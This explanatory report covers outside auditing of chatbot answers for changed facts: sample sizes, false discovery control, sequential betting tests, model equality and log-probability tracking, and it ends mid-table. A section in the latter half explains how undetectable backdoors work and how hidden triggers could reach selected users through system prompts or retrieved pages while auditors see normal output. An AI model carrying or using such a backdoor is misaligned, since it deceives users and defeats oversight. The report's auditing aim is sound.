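# Auditing and Provenance Tracking for Language Model Outputs: Can Changes to Common Knowledge Be Detected at Scale?

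## What it means for common knowledge to change in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the words so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that lets people talk to a language model. Auditing a chatbot from outside means asking it questions, storing the answers, and comparing later answers with the stored set, called the baseline. Provenance tracking means keeping a checkable record of where a text, dataset or model came from and what people have done to it since. Both are relevant because many people now get facts from chatbots, the companies behind them can change the answers whenever they like, and outsiders have no obvious way to notice.

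OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026, and its product lead Adam Fry has put the chatbot's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, and the search-analytics firm Ahrefs arrived at about 12% with data from mid-2025. These figures don't measure how many users come for facts, which a survey can measure better. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 42% had used a chatbot to find information and 60% read the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* reports these results alongside a Bocconi University study of American households. In households that gained access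 to ChatGPT's web search, conventional search queries fell by 9.4% on average. Visits from search engines to reference sites fell by 26.5%, though the researchers present that number as descriptive, not causal.

Common knowledge, in the everyday sense used here, consists of facts that most people take as settled and expect others to take as settled, such as the year a war ended, the boiling point of water at sea level, or the designer of a famous bridge. Philosophers and game theorists use the term more strictly, for what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on indefinitely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student may privately know that the instructor will be late, but it becomes common knowledge only when one of them says so aloud. The everyday sense keeps only the expectation about other people. Private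 answers put that expectation at risk, because two people who get different facts from the same chatbot can each go on assuming that the other got the same ones.

### An encyclopedia page and a chatbot answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge has changed on a small point of fact, in what looks like an ordinary correction. In an archived version, the philosopher David Lewis was the first to give an explicit analysis of common knowledge, in 1969. In the current version, the first mathematical analysis is Friedell's, from a 1967 technical report, and Lewis's is the first full philosophical one. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Common Knowledge* thanks three scholars for pointing out Friedell's work. Anyone can therefore compare the two versions, find the sentence that changed, learn why it changed, and read Friedell to decide whether the new sentence is better.

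Chatbot answers leave no public record that can be compared over time. The system generates each answer privately for one user, and the next person to ask the same question may get different wording. The company may keep logs and the user may keep a chat history, but an outsider who wants a record has to make one by asking the same questions repeatedly and saving the replies. They have to start before the change happens, because they can't collect March's answers in June unless the provider still serves the March model.

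### Why the same question gets different answers

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, turn the text so far into a score for every token on the list. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the output may stray from the likeliest token. A random draw picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the calculation starts over. As $T$ falls toward zero, the likeliest token takes all the probability. Engineers usually record the logarithm of each probability, the log probability, because the chance of a whole sentence is a product over its tokens and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

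In an invented example, everyone in a certain region learns at school that Ilse Marent designed the Kessel Bridge. When asked for the designer at temperature 1, a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Marent" and 0.10 to "Doss", the name of another engineer. For simplicity, we treat each name as one token. The log probability of "Marent" is about −0.11. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so nearly 99 answers in 100 name Marent, and at temperature zero all of them do.

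Suppose an update lowers the probability of "Marent" to 0.60. At temperature 1, the wrong name now appears in four answers out of ten instead of one. At temperature zero, the text does not change, although the probability has moved most of the way to the point where the answer would. The shift is visible only in the log probability, which is now −0.51. If the probability falls below one half, every temperature-zero answer changes at once. Temperature zero therefore hides an approaching change from an audit that reads only the text, even though it looks like the safest setting because it removes the random draw.

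Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an openly available Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

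The cause is that servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its long sums differently for different sizes. The order of a sum matters on a computer because numbers have limited precision. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The differences are usually minute, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost the same score. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate trial on a smaller model.

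Both birthplaces are correct. An auditor who happened to store one of the 992 outputs in spring and one of the 8 in autumn would have recorded a difference even though nobody had changed the model.

### The layers at which an answer can change

Even a perfectly repeatable calculation would not guarantee that the same model is still available next month. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed (the number that determines the random draw) reduces variation within one version but does not keep that version in service. The paper sorts the changes a provider can make after release into three layers. At the model layer, the weights change through further training or through quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely to save money. The system layer includes everything around the weights, such as safety filters, search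 tools and the system prompt (hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's message). The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the version that other programs call.

Changes in six places matter most to how a model answers a factual question. Training data comes before the other five, since a change there reaches users only when the developer trains the model again.

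| Where | How the answer about the Kessel Bridge could change | Who can look directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | New documents credit Doss, and the next model learns from them | The developer; others only if it publishes the data |
| Weights | Further training or a direct edit moves probability from Marent to Doss | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| System prompt | A new instruction covers how to describe the bridge | Whoever wrote it: the provider, or a business that builds on the provider's model |
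| Retrieval | A web search brings in a page that credits Doss | Whoever runs the search; users in part, if the product shows its links |
| Routing | Software sends the question to a smaller model with poorer recall | The provider |
| Personalisation | The user's location or stored notes from past chats tilt the reply | The provider; each user in part, for one account |

With retrieval, anyone who edits a web page that the search finds can change what the chatbot's users read, without any action by the provider or change to the weights. Routing is the hardest of the six for outsiders to observe. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample that discloses in its API responses which route a question took. An auditor with only one account will miss the effect of personalisation. *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes putting the same English questions to the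 Russian chatbot Alice from six Balkan countries. Alice replied in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others.

The model behind a name can change. Programs request a model by name at an endpoint, an address where the company serves it for payment. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point to a different model, while a snapshot name refers to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under the alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months, so an audit that used this name throughout would have compared several models under one label. A snapshot name is better, but it fixes at most the weights, and the provider can still change the system prompt and filters around them. A silent update is a change to users' answers that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date.

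### Three levels of access

How much an outside auditor can learn depends on the access the provider grants. With black-box access, an auditor sends questions and sees only the output text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scale, though its grey-box level can also include some of the model's internal activity. These terms vary across the field. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator is typically a business that deploys someone else's model, and so has logs, system prompts and document stores but no weights. Such a business could find an altered instruction about the Kessel Bridge in minutes but be unable to find altered weights.

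Training records fall outside this scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts them in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and internal documents. Someone with only the weights can perhaps show that the model now prefers Doss, but they would probably also want the training data to show which documents caused that preference.

Companies have reasons to limit what auditors can see at the lower levels of access. Log probabilities would help an auditor a great deal, as the bridge example suggests, but Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have also used them to work out a model's size and internal design, which developers treat as trade secrets.

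Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can make up for poor access by asking more questions. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, more questions and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. In spotting lies by four large language models, most of the gain came from the first step into the models' internal layers. None of these tasks involved searching for changed facts, but measuring a slow shift in answers resembles the first task because both estimate an average over many replies, so asking more questions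 could plausibly replace some of the information from log probabilities. The result on substituted responses suggests this is less likely to work when someone is trying to hide the change.

Even people with full access to a model miss some of its behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the best view of a system's internals, while outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. An engineer with access to every weight may not know what the chatbot is telling users in a particular town.

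### Gradual drift and targeted change

Suppose that in January, 98 out of every 100 answers name Marent as the designer of the Kessel Bridge. In February the rate is 97, in March 96, and two years after the start it is 74. This is gradual drift, a change in answers made of steps each too small to distinguish from chance variation. With a true rate of 98%, the count in a batch of 100 answers typically varies by about 1.4 by chance, so a monthly drop of one is not unusual. An auditor who compares each month only with the month before may never detect the change, but can see it easily by comparing recent answers with those saved from the first January.

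Now suppose instead that the chatbot starts to credit Doss in every answer, but only when the user asks who "designed" the bridge and not who "built" it, or only for users in one country. This is a targeted change, confined to a few facts, phrasings or groups of users. The affected users see a large change, and one well-chosen question would expose it. Yet an audit of ten thousand general-knowledge questions could miss it if none of them mentions the bridge.

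"Drift" and "targeted change" describe patterns, not motives. Drift may come from someone working slowly and deliberately, or from gradual changes in web content. A targeted change may be a planted falsehood or an engineer's correction of a mistake that a reader reported. The two can also combine, if a company or an intruder changes a single fact in small steps.

### Four questions that need separate answers

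People who worry about altered answers tend to treat four separate questions as one: whether anything changed, which facts changed, where the change came from, and whether the new answer is worse. Evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

A statistical test can detect a change in a model's outputs even when the facts in its answers stay the same. If a provider starts to store its weights less precisely, token probabilities will shift on all sorts of text, and a sensitive test can pick this up, though every answer still names Marent as the designer of the bridge. Learning which facts changed requires asking about the same facts before and after the change. The cause is even harder to identify, because if the answer now names Doss, the text alone does not show whether an edited web page, a new system prompt or new weights caused it. Asking again with web search switched off,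 where the product allows it, would give a hint.

Whether the new answer is worse depends on the facts about the bridge, which data on the model cannot settle. If a historian finds Doss's signed drawings in a city archive and the reference works accept the discovery, a model that still names Marent is faulty, even though it would pass any test of stability. A model that switches to Doss has done what its users should want, but a change detector would flag it exactly as it would flag a planted lie. Models should also change their answers when heads of government change, scientists revise their measurements, or scholars notice a forgotten report from 1967. A detected change is therefore a reason to check the sources before reporting harm.

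## How many questions an auditor must ask

A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so an auditor needs enough of them to tell a real change from random variation. That can take from a few hundred answers to tens of millions, depending on what changed and for whom.

### One fact in two periods

Suppose a chatbot names the wrong designer of the Kessel Bridge in 2% of its answers in January, and an auditor wants to notice if the rate reaches 5% by June. The usual tool is a two-sample test. It compares the share of wrong answers in the two batches and reports a change if the gap is wider than chance would normally produce. The auditor first chooses a false positive rate (how often the test may report a change that did not happen) and a power (how often it should catch a change of the expected size). By convention these are 5% and 80%. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical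 Research*, gives the number of observations that each group then needs:

$$n = \left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, $\alpha$ is the false positive rate, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing the change, which is one minus the power. The two $z$ values come from the bell curve and translate those choices into standard deviations, 1.96 for a 5% false positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. The top of the fraction measures how much single answers vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the change. For the bridge:

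$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.0196+0.0475}{0.03^2} \approx 585$$

The auditor needs about 585 answers in January and another 585 in June. The exact formula matters little, since a common variant that averages the two rates gives 588. The choice of power matters more. At 80% power the test misses one such rise in five, and reducing that to one in twenty takes about 970 answers per period. Gan remarks that the conventional settings put more weight on avoiding false alarms than on avoiding misses. That is sensible for a drug trial, but less obviously so for an auditor who can follow up a false alarm by asking more questions.

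The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Gan warns that clustered data reduce the effective sample size, and answers to a question cluster by phrasing. If the auditor uses 39 phrasings and asks each 15 times, the 585 answers may contain much less information about the model's general behaviour than answers to 585 separate phrasings would. Using the same phrasings in both periods removes most of this problem, but the result then holds only for those phrasings.

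### Ten thousand facts at once

An auditor of common knowledge will want to test more than one fact, and each extra test can raise another false alarm. With ten independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, according to *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*. With 10,000 facts tested at the same rate, the auditor should expect about 500 false alarms in every round, which would make a handful of real changes hard to identify.

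The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false positive rate by the number of tests. The auditor then tests each fact at 0.0005% instead of 5%. This raises the first $z$ value from 1.96 to 4.56 and the number of answers needed per fact from 585 to about 2,180, or some 22 million per period for the whole list. The total is large mainly because the list is long. Making the threshold 10,000 times as strict less than quadruples the number of answers per fact, because the tails of the bell curve fall off very quickly.

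The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm anywhere on the list. An auditor who plans to check every alarm may not need that much protection. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised. At a false discovery rate of 5%, a list of 100 reported changes would contain about five false ones on average.

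Their procedure starts from each fact's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. *Bon-EV*, a paper on testing in genetics, describes the steps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with a threshold of $(i/m)\alpha$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last rank at which the p-value is below its threshold, and reports a change for that fact and all those ranked before it. With 10,000 facts, the threshold is 0.000005 at rank 1 and 0.0005 at rank 100.

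The more facts have changed, the fewer answers per fact false discovery control requires. Its threshold at rank 1 is the same as Bonferroni's, as *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out, so it requires just as many answers when only one fact has changed. If the error rate has risen from 2% to 5% on 100 facts, about 1,420 answers per fact are enough to catch 80% of them. If it has risen on 1,000 facts, about 1,020 are enough. False discovery control is therefore suited to detecting a broad update that changes many answers, but gives little help against someone who alters one.

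The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated. Changes in a language model's answers may well be correlated, since one update can change many of them at once. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers other kinds of dependence, but its lower thresholds reduce the saving.

### Why drift calls for a fixed baseline

Suppose the error rate for the bridge again rises from 2% to 5%, but by 0.1 percentage points a month over 30 months. An auditor who compares each month with the one before has to tell 2.0% from 2.1%, which by the formula requires about 315,000 answers per month. The number is this large because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. As Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain in *Statistical primer*, halving the difference that a study has to detect quadruples the sample it needs. Later steps need even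 more answers, because answers vary more as the error rate rises, and telling 4.9% from 5.0% takes about 739,000.

With only 585 answers a month, month-to-month comparison is practically useless for detecting this drift. The first comparison would have a 5.2% chance of raising an alarm, versus 5% if nothing had changed. The auditor could run the test for two and a half years, see one or two alarms, and have no reason to think they meant anything.

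Comparing each month with the stored answers from the start is much cheaper, since the total change keeps growing:

| Months since the baseline | Error rate | Answers needed per period to tell it from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 315,000 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3,820 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 1,140 |
| 30 | 5.0% | 585 |

An auditor who can check about 4,000 answers a month would therefore have a good chance of noticing the drift after ten months, when the chatbot is wrong in 3% of its answers. Comparing neighbouring months with the same number of answers would probably never reveal it.

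The auditor should keep the first set of answers as the baseline for every later audit, along with the exact wording of the questions and the settings that produced those answers. If the auditor replaces the baseline each time an audit finds no change, any drift that has already occurred becomes part of the new baseline. If the correct answer to a question changes, the auditor can drop that question and keep the rest.

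Collecting more baseline answers than the first comparison requires is also useful, since the January model may be unavailable by June. Storing 5,850 answers instead of 585 gives a more precise baseline rate, so each later batch needs only about 430 answers to detect the rise to 5%.

### Why averages miss a targeted change

Many audits report a single score, such as the share of wrong answers over a large set of questions. If one fact in 10,000 flips from nearly always right to always wrong, the average error rate goes from 2.00% to about 2.01%. By the same formula, detecting that rise would take about 31 million answers per period. A positive result would show only that the average had changed, not which fact had changed.

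Asking about the facts one by one works far better when the flip is complete. Suppose the auditor asks each of the 10,000 questions once in January and once in June. An unchanged fact with a 2% error rate has a 3.92% chance (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) of getting a right answer in one month and a wrong one in the other. That makes about 392 disagreements by chance, and the flipped fact very likely adds one more.

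The auditor then asks each of these 393 or so questions ten more times. The model gets the flipped fact wrong every time, while the chance of five or more wrong answers in ten for an unchanged fact is less than one in a million. The June round takes about 14,000 answers, compared with 22 million for the full Bonferroni design, and misses the flip only if the one January answer for that fact was wrong. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends false discovery control in genetics and brain research because researchers in those fields similarly pick candidates from a large set and then test them more rigorously in follow-up experiments.

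Real facts do not all have the same error rate, which complicates the second stage. A model may all along have given the right year for some obscure event only half the time. Such a fact will often turn up among the disagreements, and ten more answers in June can't show whether the model's answers varied just as much in January. It would be safer to ask each question several times when collecting the baseline. Ten times each comes to 100,000 answers, still a small fraction of 22 million.

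The two-stage screen rarely detects small shifts. A fact whose error rate has risen from 2% to 5% has a 6.8% chance of appearing among the disagreements, compared with 3.9% for an unchanged fact. If it does appear, ten further questions will produce an average of 0.5 wrong answers. An auditor who cares about small shifts in single facts must either use the larger samples or choose a short list of facts that matter enough to watch closely.

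All of this assumes that the auditor's questions can bring out the changed answer. Suppose a chatbot credits Doss only in one conversation out of 100,000, for example when a certain rare phrase comes up. If $q$ is the share of conversations affected, $n$ random probes include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For $q$ = 1/100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 probes for a 95% chance of seeing the changed answer at least once. Even then, the auditor may not recognize it, because at an ordinary error rate of 2%, those probes will also produce about 6,000 other wrong answers, and nothing distinguishes the changed one from the rest. The calculation also assumes that the probes resemble real users' conversations, which fails if the changed answer appears only for accounts in a country where the auditor has none.

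### Looking more than once

An auditor who monitors a chatbot will want to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they are convincing. The two-sample test does not allow this, because its 5% false positive rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate. It rises more slowly than it would with separate tests, because successive tests share most of their data, but an auditor who never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

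Sequential tests solve this, and a popular recent kind works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, answer by answer, that something has changed. The odds are set so that the bets make no profit on average if nothing has changed. For the bridge, the stake could grow by a factor of 2.5 (5% divided by 2%) after each wrong answer and shrink by a factor of 0.969 (95% divided by 98%) after each right one. If the true error rate is still 2%, these factors average out to 1. The stake is an example of what statisticians call an e-value, a quantity that can't exceed 1 on average when nothing has changed.

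A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits how often luck can make the bettor rich:

$$P\left(\text{the stake } W \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor reports a change when the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. If the new error rate is 5%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 200 answers on average. This average assumes the auditor knows the January rate exactly and has guessed the new one correctly.

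A long period without change makes a later change slower to detect, though. After 1,000 answers from an unchanged model, the bettor typically has about five millionths of the stake left. If the error rate then jumps to 5%, the bettor needs around 750 more answers just to recover the original stake. The auditor can reduce this problem by dividing the stake in advance among bets that start in different months. This keeps the guarantee, but each bet starts with less.

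Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this type for language models. The auditor sends the same prompts to a baseline model and to the current one, and a scoring program gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, for instance for how toxic it is. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, and bets on the next batch. With $b_i$ and $b_i'$ as the two scores for prompt $i$, and $\phi$ as the network from the previous round, the stake after batch $t$ is

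$$W_t = W_{t-1}\prod_i \frac{1+\phi(b_i)-\phi(b_i')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. At zero, the test checks for any change in the distribution of scores. A higher tolerance reduces every payout, so the stake can grow reliably only if the two distributions are further apart than the auditor will accept. The distance between them is the largest average gap that a network of the permitted kind could produce.

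In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues trained each of three small open models (from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families) on unsafe replies to undo its safety training, saving ten versions along the way. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it detected the more distant ones with fewer samples.

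To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using both their sequential test and the conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which they repeated after every batch. In 24 runs per model, the sequential test raised one false alarm for Llama (4.2%) and none for the other two models. The conventional test raised two for Llama and two for Gemma (8.3% each). With so few runs, the sequential test's mathematical guarantee is a much better reason to trust it than these counts are.

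The next experiment imitated an outside auditor checking whether harmless-looking updates had made a model more toxic. Richter and colleagues trained Llama on five groups of unrelated tasks, and toxicity rose in all five cases. The model trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the distance between Llama and itself under different sampling settings, the test flagged all five. The detection rate fell, as it should, when the tolerance approached each model's true distance.

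Richter and colleagues' translation study shows how much the result depends on the tolerance. They tested whether a different model translates differently enough to matter, and set the tolerance to the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the small Llama model, the examples raised the average score on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) only from 0.168 to 0.177. A rival model, Aya, scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 samples. For the large Llama model, the examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was more than eight times as high. The test found no significant difference from a larger Aya model, which scored 0.123, even after 600 samples.

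The test worked as intended in both cases. But an auditor of facts who bases the tolerance on how much answers vary with the wording of the question could likewise accept a large change. Choosing a tolerance is also awkward because the estimated distances in the toxicity study were still rising with more data when the data ran out.

For settled facts, the score could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which avoids having to measure something as vague as toxicity. Richter and colleagues state a more serious limit. Their test compares whole distributions of scores and is not designed to find isolated changes that general testing may never reveal. One flipped fact among 10,000 is such a change.

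Sequential testing suits gradual drift better, provided the baseline stays fixed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that adds up evidence over repeated checks of 800 short requests. The tool needed 18 checks to recognise a small change in temperature that no single check had established. After an alarm, it adopts the latest check as its new baseline, so an auditor concerned about drift should keep the old one as well.

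### Changes that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some changes, unlike those discussed so far, asking more questions does not help. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and imagined a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train one for loan decisions. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter an application very slightly and get the decision they want.

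Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. The checker changes the output if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it alone. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. This is true even if the auditor can query both the original and the altered model, so a stored baseline does not help.

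The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, though much of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The result also applies only to efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It does not hold for tests with unlimited computing power.

An engineer who can inspect the model might still notice the signature checker. The second construction hides the backdoor from that engineer too, but only in much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and does not change afterward. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. Distinguishing these numbers from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices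 (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since developers normally train the random weights further, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

Later work is closer to applying to real systems, but a gap remains. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models whose developers scramble the finished program using a special technique similar to encryption. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), that technique remains impractical, and the original hidden-pattern construction does not work for pre-trained models because their weights do not follow a known random distribution.

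These theorems don't rule out detecting changes to common knowledge in general. The backdoor escapes detection because it leaves practically every ordinary input alone. If a chatbot starts telling the public that Doss designed the Kessel Bridge, an auditor can ask the same plain questions that produce that answer for the public. Anyone who wants to mislead many people has to let the false answer appear in many conversations, which makes it easier to sample. The theorems also don't rule out detecting ordinary drift, careless updates or quantization, since none of these involves a secret key.

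The danger arises when someone other than the user supplies the backdoor's trigger. A provider could insert a signed string into the hidden instructions for selected users, or an outsider could put one on a web page that the chatbot retrieves. The users would then read the altered answer without knowing that a key exists, while an auditor who never receives the string would see only normal behaviour. Saved conversations would help the auditor if they included the complete input. With the signature construction, the auditor can replay a triggered input to set off the backdoor again, but can't make a new trigger. The hidden-pattern construction is more fragile, because an observer who has seen one triggered input can work out how to trigger any other.

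## Tests that detect a changed model behind an API

An auditor can detect most changes to a provider's model with a few arbitrary prompts, without asking about any particular fact, because these changes shift the model's output slightly on almost every prompt. In some cases, this costs less than a dollar a year. However, a positive result does not show which answers have changed.

Early studies used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Leshin and colleagues summarise the study as finding measurable shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour over several months. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the versions openly differed. The comparison therefore showed how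 much models can differ between versions, not that a provider had altered a model it presented as fixed.

Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, replaced the benchmark score with a two-sample test on the text itself. The null hypothesis is that two endpoints give every possible answer $y$ to each prompt $x$ with the same probability:

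$$H_0:\quad P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test}$$

$Q$ is the endpoint under audit. $P$ can be the same endpoint at an earlier date or a trusted copy of the model that the auditor runs from published weights.

The auditor can't estimate these probabilities one by one, because a 50-token answer can take so many forms that the same one may never appear twice. The test instead measures how similar answers are. Its similarity score, $k$, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the endpoints, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

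$$\mathrm{MMD}=E[k(y_P,y_P')]+E[k(y_Q,y_Q')]-2E[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

The first two terms are each the average similarity between two answers from the same endpoint, and the third uses the average similarity between answers from different endpoints. If the endpoints are identical, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

In the Kessel Bridge example with one-token answers, the model names Marent with probability 0.90 and Doss with 0.10 in January, and with 0.60 and 0.40 in June. Two January answers match with probability 0.82 (0.81 + 0.01), two June answers with probability 0.52, and a January answer matches a June answer with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. Sampling can produce a nonzero distance even if the model has not changed, so the auditor shuffles answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the distance is at least as large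 as the one observed.

In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker against mild quantization. When the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, as an auditor must if the endpoint returns only text, the test detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B in 7% of trials, barely above the 5% false positive rate, and a 4-bit version in every trial.

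The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in summer 2024, each serving one of four Llama models whose weights Meta has published. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed significantly from Meta's weights, including Perplexity's endpoints for all four models. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a different model.

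A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI's endpoints all passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantization. (Liang co-founded Together AI and disclosed this role in the paper. The team did not share results with any provider before publication.) The audit compared endpoints with published weights at only one time, so it shows that endpoints with the same model name can differ, but not that any of them changed while users relied on it.

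### One letter in, one token out

Token probabilities contain much more information than the tokens themselves, as the bridge example showed. Chauvin and colleagues use this to audit models with very short requests. Their method, log probability tracking, sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Providers that support this return log probabilities for 5 to 20 candidates.

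In the experiments, each test used ten such responses from each period. Identical requests produce slightly different log probabilities, partly because of the batching effect described earlier, so an auditor who simply checked for equality would get constant false alarms. The method instead averages each token's log probability over the ten responses. If a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

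$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of different tokens that appeared in any list, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$. Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in January and −0.53, −1.15 and −3.10 in June. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, so $S$ is 0.06.

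Whether 0.06 is large depends on how noisy the endpoint is. A permutation test checks this without assuming that the noise has a particular shape. The auditor pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates $S$, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the one from the split by date. If the model has not changed, the split by date is no different from a random split and should rarely give an unusually large $S$.

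A model's reply to "x" can reveal training on an unrelated subject such as cookery, because fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) typically alters all of the model's weights, and those weights also produce the reply to "x". Quantization typically alters all the weights too. Longer prompts helped very little in the experiments, where a prompt of 33 tokens improved detection by only about one percentage point.

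To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion weights, for a total of 290 versions with changes of graded size. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, using one real conversation between a user and GPT-4 per step. Others had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed (pruning), or had random noise added to every weight.

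They compared log probability tracking with Gao and colleagues' test and with repeated questions from the algebra part of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. The area under the curve in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

| Method | Area under the curve (95% interval) | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
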